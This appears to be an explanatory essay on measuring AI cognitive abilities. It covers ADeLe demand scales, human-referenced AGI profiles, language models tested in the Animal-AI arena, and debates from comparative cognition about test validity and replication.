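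| New to the predictor | Demand levels | Fine-tuned model | Word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The advantage of the scales is clearest in the last row, which is also closest to what a user wants to know before giving a model unfamiliar work. This result is good evidence that the ratings carry over to new material, but weaker evidence for the list of abilities, because some of the predictive power comes from how unusual, long or guessable a question is. Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% "accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 version of the paper, 0.88 is GPT-4o's score on the measure in the table for new questions from familiar benchmarks, not the share of forecasts that were correct. The score drops to 0.83 when the whole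 benchmark is new.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents the work as resolving a long argument about whether AI can reason. According to Microsoft's summary, researchers reached opposite conclusions because they used different tests, and the same model can score above 90% on an easy "reasoning" test and below 15% on a hard one. This probably explains much of the disagreement, but some of it was about how models reach their answers, which cannot be determined from success rates.

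Other researchers have already used the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose smaller sets of test questions, so that evaluation costs less. But the original question set had few questions at level 5 or above, and the best of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, still got many of those right. Much stronger models have appeared since. Zhou and colleagues proposed extending each scale to level 10 with a second set of descriptions.

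The team is still interested in comparing species. Its *ADELE technical blog* suggests that the same basic capabilities may appear, to different degrees, in humans, animals and machines. This is still a hypothesis, because the paper estimated abilities only for language models answering written questions. The scales do not fully cover navigation, and most of the questions require no spatial reasoning, so the skills that Animal-AI tests most heavily are nearly absent from the evaluation.

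### Cambridge and Google DeepMind in 2026

Hernández-Orallo is now director of research at the Leverhulme Centre, on partial leave from his chair in Valencia. His current projects are mostly about language models that act as agents, including a benchmark for data-science work with Pacchiardi and Cheke. He also runs an international training programme on AI evaluation and sits on the scientific panel of the EU's AI Office.

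In August 2026 he, Cheke and five others published "The next Turing tests" in Science. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), they argue that researchers should stop measuring AI by how closely it matches or replaces a person. They propose three questions instead. Does the system have the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for its role? Does working with it make people more capable or leave them dependent? Is its use good for society as a whole? Answering the first question requires something like a cognitive profile. Testing the system alone could not answer the other two, because they concern what happens to people over months or years.

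In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a different framework, which uses human abilities as the standard for judging how close AI is to artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. The detailed list includes object permanence under problem solving.

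Testing would have three stages. First, the system does a wide range of tasks that target particular faculties. Ideally these are held-out tasks, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results. Second, a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Third, the researchers calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each one. The document contains no results, and its three example profiles describe hypothetical systems.

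These are also called cognitive profiles, but they measure something different from the profiles in a measurement layout. Juohmaru's navigation score is a distance, so it would stay the same whoever else took the test, while a percentile depends on the people in the sample. A percentile is easier to understand, but it is little help in predicting which tasks the system will fail.

The framework's first and corresponding author is Ryan Burnell, listed there only with a Google DeepMind affiliation. A Ryan Burnell also co-authored the measurement-layout paper, with affiliations at Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, and the Leverhulme Centre lists an associate fellow of that name. These are very probably the same person, since they share a name and a specialism.

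In the document itself, Burnell and colleagues acknowledge a narrower influence. They thank Cheke and Hernández-Orallo for feedback and cite a 2019 paper on item response theory that Hernández-Orallo co-wrote, but they do not mention Animal-AI or measurement layouts. Held-out tests and human comparisons also featured in the Animal-AI work, but they are too common in AI research to show influence. The term "cognitive profile" does not show it either, since psychologists were already using the term in 1980.

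## Language models and the objections to animal tests, 2021 to 2026

Zhou and colleagues' scales rate written questions, so they reveal little about whether a language model could get round a wall to reach something behind it. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, a 2024 study by Matteo Mecattaf, Ben Slater and colleagues, opens with the remark that such models can do your physics homework but might not find their way to the classroom. To investigate, Mecattaf and colleagues let language models steer the Animal-AI agent.

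### Three language models in the arena

The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 40 tasks that children had already played. Agents in the 2019 competition chose an action at every time step, but running a large model that often would have cost too much. The models instead wrote short scripts using three commands. "Go" moves the agent forwards or backwards by a given number of body widths, and "Turn" rotates it by a given number of degrees. "Think" has no effect in the arena but lets the model write down what it sees and plans to do. After each script, the model received one new image and a note of its reward and health, then wrote the next, up to a limit of 30 scripts per episode. A written introduction explained the objects and dangers and gave tips on judging distances.

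Each model attempted every task three times, which makes 12 trials per level. The models passed some trials on levels 1 and 2 (food retrieval and simple preferences) and a few on levels 5, 6 and 8. The children did better than the models on every level. None of the models outscored the top ten competition entrants on any level. The models and the entrants scored about the same on levels 3, 8, 9 and 10, but success was so rare on those levels that a real difference could easily have been missed.

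The three groups competed on unequal terms because the entrants had trained for the arena and the children could learn from one task to the next, while the models started every task afresh.

In a second experiment, Mecattaf and colleagues gave the models a worked example, with pictures of a simple level and the scripts that solved it, as a counterpart to the children's introductory video. They tried this only on levels 1 to 3 because scores on the later levels were already close to zero. The example made no notable difference overall. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, Gemini got worse on both, and Claude did slightly worse on level 1 and better on level 2. One extra pass in 12 trials raises a score by about eight percentage points, so most of these changes could be noise.

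The study appeared in conference proceedings in November 2025, but the models tested date from the first half of 2024. No newer language model seems to have been tested in Animal-AI itself. The nearest recent evidence comes from other benchmarks. *CheeseBench* (2026) adapts laboratory tests for rodents to language models and cites the Animal-AI testbed. *WorldLeague* (November 2026) covers 13 AI systems that pursue goals through physical interaction. The best of them, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 28.58 out of 100 and fully succeeded on 13 of 60 tasks. This suggests that newer models still have trouble with physical tasks, though it does not predict how Claude Fable 5.2 would score in Animal-AI.

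### Clumsy steering

A model that fails to reach the food may have understood the problem but steered badly. The agent turns in steps of 6 degrees, so a model can be up to 3 degrees off target even when it picks the best available angle. Over 20 units, half the width of the arena, this puts the agent about one unit to the side, just enough to miss a food sphere one unit across. Children and trained agents turn in the same steps but can correct their course on the way, which the language models could not do because they saw nothing while a script was running.

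Mecattaf and colleagues often saw a model line up almost correctly, narrowly miss and then need several more scripts to come back. A model that turned 180 degrees could fail to see food at its side. The limit of 30 scripts was especially restrictive in arenas with a lot of food to collect. The researchers concede that on some tasks the difficulty of controlling the agent may have far outweighed the cognitive difficulty.

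Psychologists call this the problem of performance and competence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses it in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her keynote at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025. One of her examples is object permanence. Piaget saw that infants under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not understand that it still exists. Many later researchers thought he had underestimated them. The infants may forget the toy or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to get it.

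Mitchell's own group found something similar when it gave several AI models visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule and apply it to a grid of colours. The models did badly, but in some cases they produced the right rule and then failed to apply it because they got the size of the grid wrong.

Mecattaf and colleagues propose remedies that include letting a model act frame by frame, training a second model to turn plain-language instructions into movements, and fine-tuning the language model on recordings of simple navigation. Finer control would help, but results from a fine-tuned model would no longer describe the model that users get. The researchers also suggest moving to the larger test batteries for object permanence and affordances, which include control tasks.

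Control tasks are the better remedy, but they work only if the model can pass them. The models of 2024 were unreliable even at simple food retrieval, so their failures on level 8 are almost no evidence about whether they could keep track of a hidden object, though they are good evidence that the models could not do the tasks through this set of commands.

### Simpler explanations for success

Passing a test is also ambiguous, because an agent can pass without having the ability being tested. The made-up agents for which the measurement layout gave wrong results had no object permanence, but they passed nearly every test by going to where they had last seen the food. In animal research, the usual rival explanation for a pass is associative learning.

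Johan Lind thinks his colleagues underrate associative learning. In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), he described a paradox: researchers who study animal cognition play down what associative learning can do, while in AI research, associative models beat people at chess. Lind and Vera Vinken examined the issue in the Animal-AI arena in a 2021 study. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina, in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, place Lind and Vinken's work among attempts to extend formal models of association to sophisticated behaviour.

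If Lind is right about how much associative learning can achieve, a pass in the Animal-AI arena is hard to interpret. PPO and Dreamer-v3 also learn from rewards, and associative learning may be how such agents become intelligent, so it would be strange to treat it as an alternative to intelligence that a test has to rule out.

One reply is that the choice between association and cognition is a poor one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* reports several arguments for this view. The philosopher Mike Dacey, for example, regards "association" as an abstract placeholder that many mechanisms could fill. Alex Taylor and colleagues recommend "signature testing", which examines the whole pattern of a subject's errors, limits and biases as well as its successes. An agent that follows the last-seen rule and one that tracks hidden food may both score 95%, but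 they should make different errors.

Mitchell's broader worry is that researchers often give AI systems exams designed for people, such as IQ tests or medical licensing exams, and assume that a pass means what it would mean for a person. She calls this an anthropomorphic assumption, because a model may have memorised the answer, adapted it from something similar in its training data or found a shortcut in the questions. Her group's grid-puzzle study also presented the puzzles to the models as text, and again the researchers asked for the rule as well as the answer. When they got the grid right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the AI models about 70%.

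None of this is a criticism of Animal-AI. Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow methods from people who study animals and babies, and one of the papers she recommends is by Voudouris and colleagues. She most values researchers' habit of designing control experiments that could disprove their own hypotheses. Her standard example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A commission declared the ability genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or was out of sight, because the horse had been reading people's faces to tell when to stop.

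This kind of scrutiny is slow. In 2007, researchers reported that infants prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012, a second group found that the infants might simply like the way the climbing puppet bounced at the top. The original team disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Infants didn't change during those 17 years, but companies replace language models within months, so a model may be out of use before anyone works out how it passed a test. Controls that researchers can generate automatically and run on each new model, as the object-permanence battery allows, are probably the only practical answer, although they cover only the shortcuts that somebody has already thought of.

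### Trouble in the parent field

Farrar and Ostojić (2019), in *The illusion of science in comparative cognition*, argued that the structure of comparative cognition as a field makes it almost impossible to tell how accurate many of its claims are. They wrote that researchers are biased towards confirming exceptional abilities in animals, probably report many false positives, and have no formal method for showing that an animal lacks an ability. In Boyle's (2021) summary of their argument, the field's constant criticism of methods creates an "illusion" of rigour that hides these problems.

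The evidence on the reliability of animal cognition research is mixed. In *Trialling Meta-Research in Comparative Cognition* (2020), Farrar, Altschul and colleagues surveyed 116 experiments on how animals understand physical objects, from 63 papers covering 43 species. They found that researchers were probably right in many of their conclusions about individual animals. The evidence for effects across groups of animals was weaker, and some of the published effects were probably too large. Michael Beran, a psychologist quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the field "an absolute beacon for replication efforts", because new studies often begin by repeating old ones. But researchers may not publish failed replications.

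Matthew Crosby defended Animal-AI by arguing that moving the tests into software solves most of the problems peculiar to working with animals. This is partly right. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* describes three obstacles to repeating an animal study exactly: other researchers may have no access to the species, animals behave differently from site to site, and samples are often too small to show whether the original and the repeat disagree.

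Software removes most of the problems that animal tests have with access and testing sites, because anyone can download the arena and run the same task on the same agent. Commercial language models reintroduce some of these problems, because their owners can change or withdraw them. Mecattaf and colleagues warn that others can reproduce their results only if the companies leave the tested versions unchanged. Even then the answers may vary, since the models responded differently from trial to trial at the setting meant to minimize randomness.

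Testing artificial agents only partly solves the problem of small samples. A trained agent can take ten thousand tests without getting tired or bored, but the results still describe one individual. The language-model study therefore gives a range for the children and the competition entrants but a single figure for each model. To learn about PPO in general, researchers have to train many PPO agents from scratch, and the largest comparison so far with children on hidden objects used five. Voudouris also co-wrote *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research* (Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton, 2021), which deals with small and idiosyncratic samples in animal studies.

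Crosby also argued that a large battery discourages trophy hunting, the search for one spectacular result. A researcher who reports all 900 tests is less able to pick out a flattering one. Researchers still have many other ways to be selective, such as choosing a favourable prompt or training programme, or not publishing. Mitchell describes a bias against negative results in AI research too, where people who report them risk being called "AI deniers".

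Two of the deeper complaints about animal tests apply almost as much to software agents. The first is Farrar and Ostojić's point about showing that an ability is absent. A measurement layout helps a little because it can give a low estimate with a margin of error, but the estimate is only as good as the designer's list of features. The second complaint is about validity. If a test with chicks does not measure object permanence, neither does a faithful copy of it in the arena, however many times an agent takes it. More trials would also not help with the conceptual problems about whether animals have higher-order thoughts. Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, thinks these problems are intractable and that comparative psychologists are stuck on them.

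### A sphere for a body

Jeremy Lucas and Isabeau Prémont-Schwarz call the agent itself "rudimentary and unrealistic" because a sphere that rolls and pushes cannot be used to study the mental abilities involved in moving a body. The agent in their alternative, *Articulated Animal AI*, has a head and four legs with two joints each. Each joint bends up to 90 degrees vertically and 45 degrees sideways. They made the head light so the agent would be less likely to drag it along the ground.

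They kept the ten levels of the competition and added one at each end. The new final level tests body awareness by placing food across rough ground. The new first level puts food directly in front of the agent, because an agent with eight joints has to learn to walk before it can fetch anything. Layouts are random, to address their further complaint that hand-placed objects make it too easy for an agent to learn particular arenas. A training programme selects the tasks on which the agent's results vary most, on the theory that these are the tasks it is learning or forgetting.

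The extra first level shows a drawback of a more realistic body. An agent with legs may fail a detour test because it fell over. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz reported no results from trained agents, so nobody yet knows whether testing an agent with limbs reveals anything about cognition that testing the spherical agent does not. The limbs do not obviously help with tool use, since the new agent has legs but no hands.

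Voudouris's 2025 paper defends the agent's simple body on practical grounds. Agents with only a few possible actions train quickly, and children, adults and perhaps other primates can play the same game. Crosby thought that the interactions open to an agent matter more than the shape of its body, and that more complex bodies could be added once agents had mastered the existing tests.

A related worry is that a simulation can leave out what made a task hard. Voudouris and colleagues discuss an experiment, outside Animal-AI, in which cockatoos had to remove a metal disc and then a bar from a puzzle box to get a reward. The computer model of the experiment represented removing the disc as a yes-or-no variable, although the birds had to use their beaks and claws delicately to do it. Voudouris and colleagues reply that all models simplify, and that researchers should state what each model omits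 and combine modelling with experiments on real animals.

That seems right, so the sphere is good enough for testing whether an agent can find its way round a barrier or remember where food went, since these abilities depend little on having limbs. It is not good enough for testing tool use, which depends on limbs a great deal, as the children found when they tried to drag food with a hook.

### The order of progress

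Crosby and colleagues had presented animal cognition tasks as a stepping stone towards human-like intelligence, but AI developed in a different order. Language models, which learned largely from text, solved major open problems in mathematics before anyone had shown that they could pass these tests.

The founders may have been wrong about the order. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to get a computer to perform like an adult on intelligence tests, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Recent progress fits his observation better than it fits the stepping-stone claim. However, Crosby had accepted that solving the tests would not directly help a program play Go or handle long sequences of symbols, and he left open whether general intelligence required solving the tests.

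Language models' success at mathematics clearly disproves the idea that AI had to pass animal tests before it could do advanced reasoning. It does not quite prove that the models lack the underlying abilities, which they might have even if no one has tested for them properly. They may also have learned a usable substitute from text, since the people who wrote it had physical common sense. But Claude Fable 5.2's 13 successes out of 60 make it harder to argue that a strong grasp of the physical world must come first, unless most of its failures turn out to be steering errors.

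A version of the stronger claim still has defenders. *Situation Perception* (2026) calls the ability in its title "a necessary primitive" for superintelligence. It gives the example of an apple released from a hand, which people know will fall without solving any equations, because they have experience of a physical world. The paper cites Voudouris's work on object permanence and treats such tests as a way to find out whether an agent can represent a situation that persists while part of it is out of sight. This explains well why the tests are interesting, but it is a weak argument that the ability is necessary, because the way people predict a falling apple does not rule out other ways of predicting it, or other routes to very advanced reasoning.

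On the second reading, physical common sense is a separate ability, worth measuring whether or not it comes first. Mecattaf and colleagues hold this view because developers increasingly use language models to direct other systems, including robots, and a model that answers questions about objects correctly may still act badly among them. Mitchell also warns against inferring broad abilities from narrow tests. She quotes a group of AI scholars who wrote, before the recent proofs, that a high score on olympiad problems does not establish expert mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability. The proofs have weakened the scholars' doubt about mathematics but not their doubt about common sense, because a proof is no evidence either way about whether a model can get round a transparent wall.

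Recent research treats these abilities as separate. In *PhysicsMind* (2026), which tests basic mechanics with pictures and questions, GPT-5 did best on balance and levers, with 70% on each, while the smaller o4-mini did best on Newton's first law, with 85%. Random guessing would score about 25%. The models date from 2025, but their uneven scores are a reason not to treat even elementary physics as one skill. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, built a test of object permanence and solidity for 14 video-generation models. Their software varies the lighting, camera angle and speed of each scene while keeping the structure of the psychological task, much as the Animal-AI batteries vary the surface features of their tasks.

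The second reading is better supported, but it is a much more modest claim than the founders made. It also means that animal-style tests compete with more direct ones. Someone who wants to know whether a model can run a robot could test it on a robot's work instead of on finding hidden food, and benchmarks like *WorldLeague* come closer to doing that. The argument for animal-style tests is that their controls can help explain a failure, which is useful because different faults need different repairs. A robot that leaves a cup behind a box, for example, may have forgotten the cup, misjudged the gap or never seen the cup at all.
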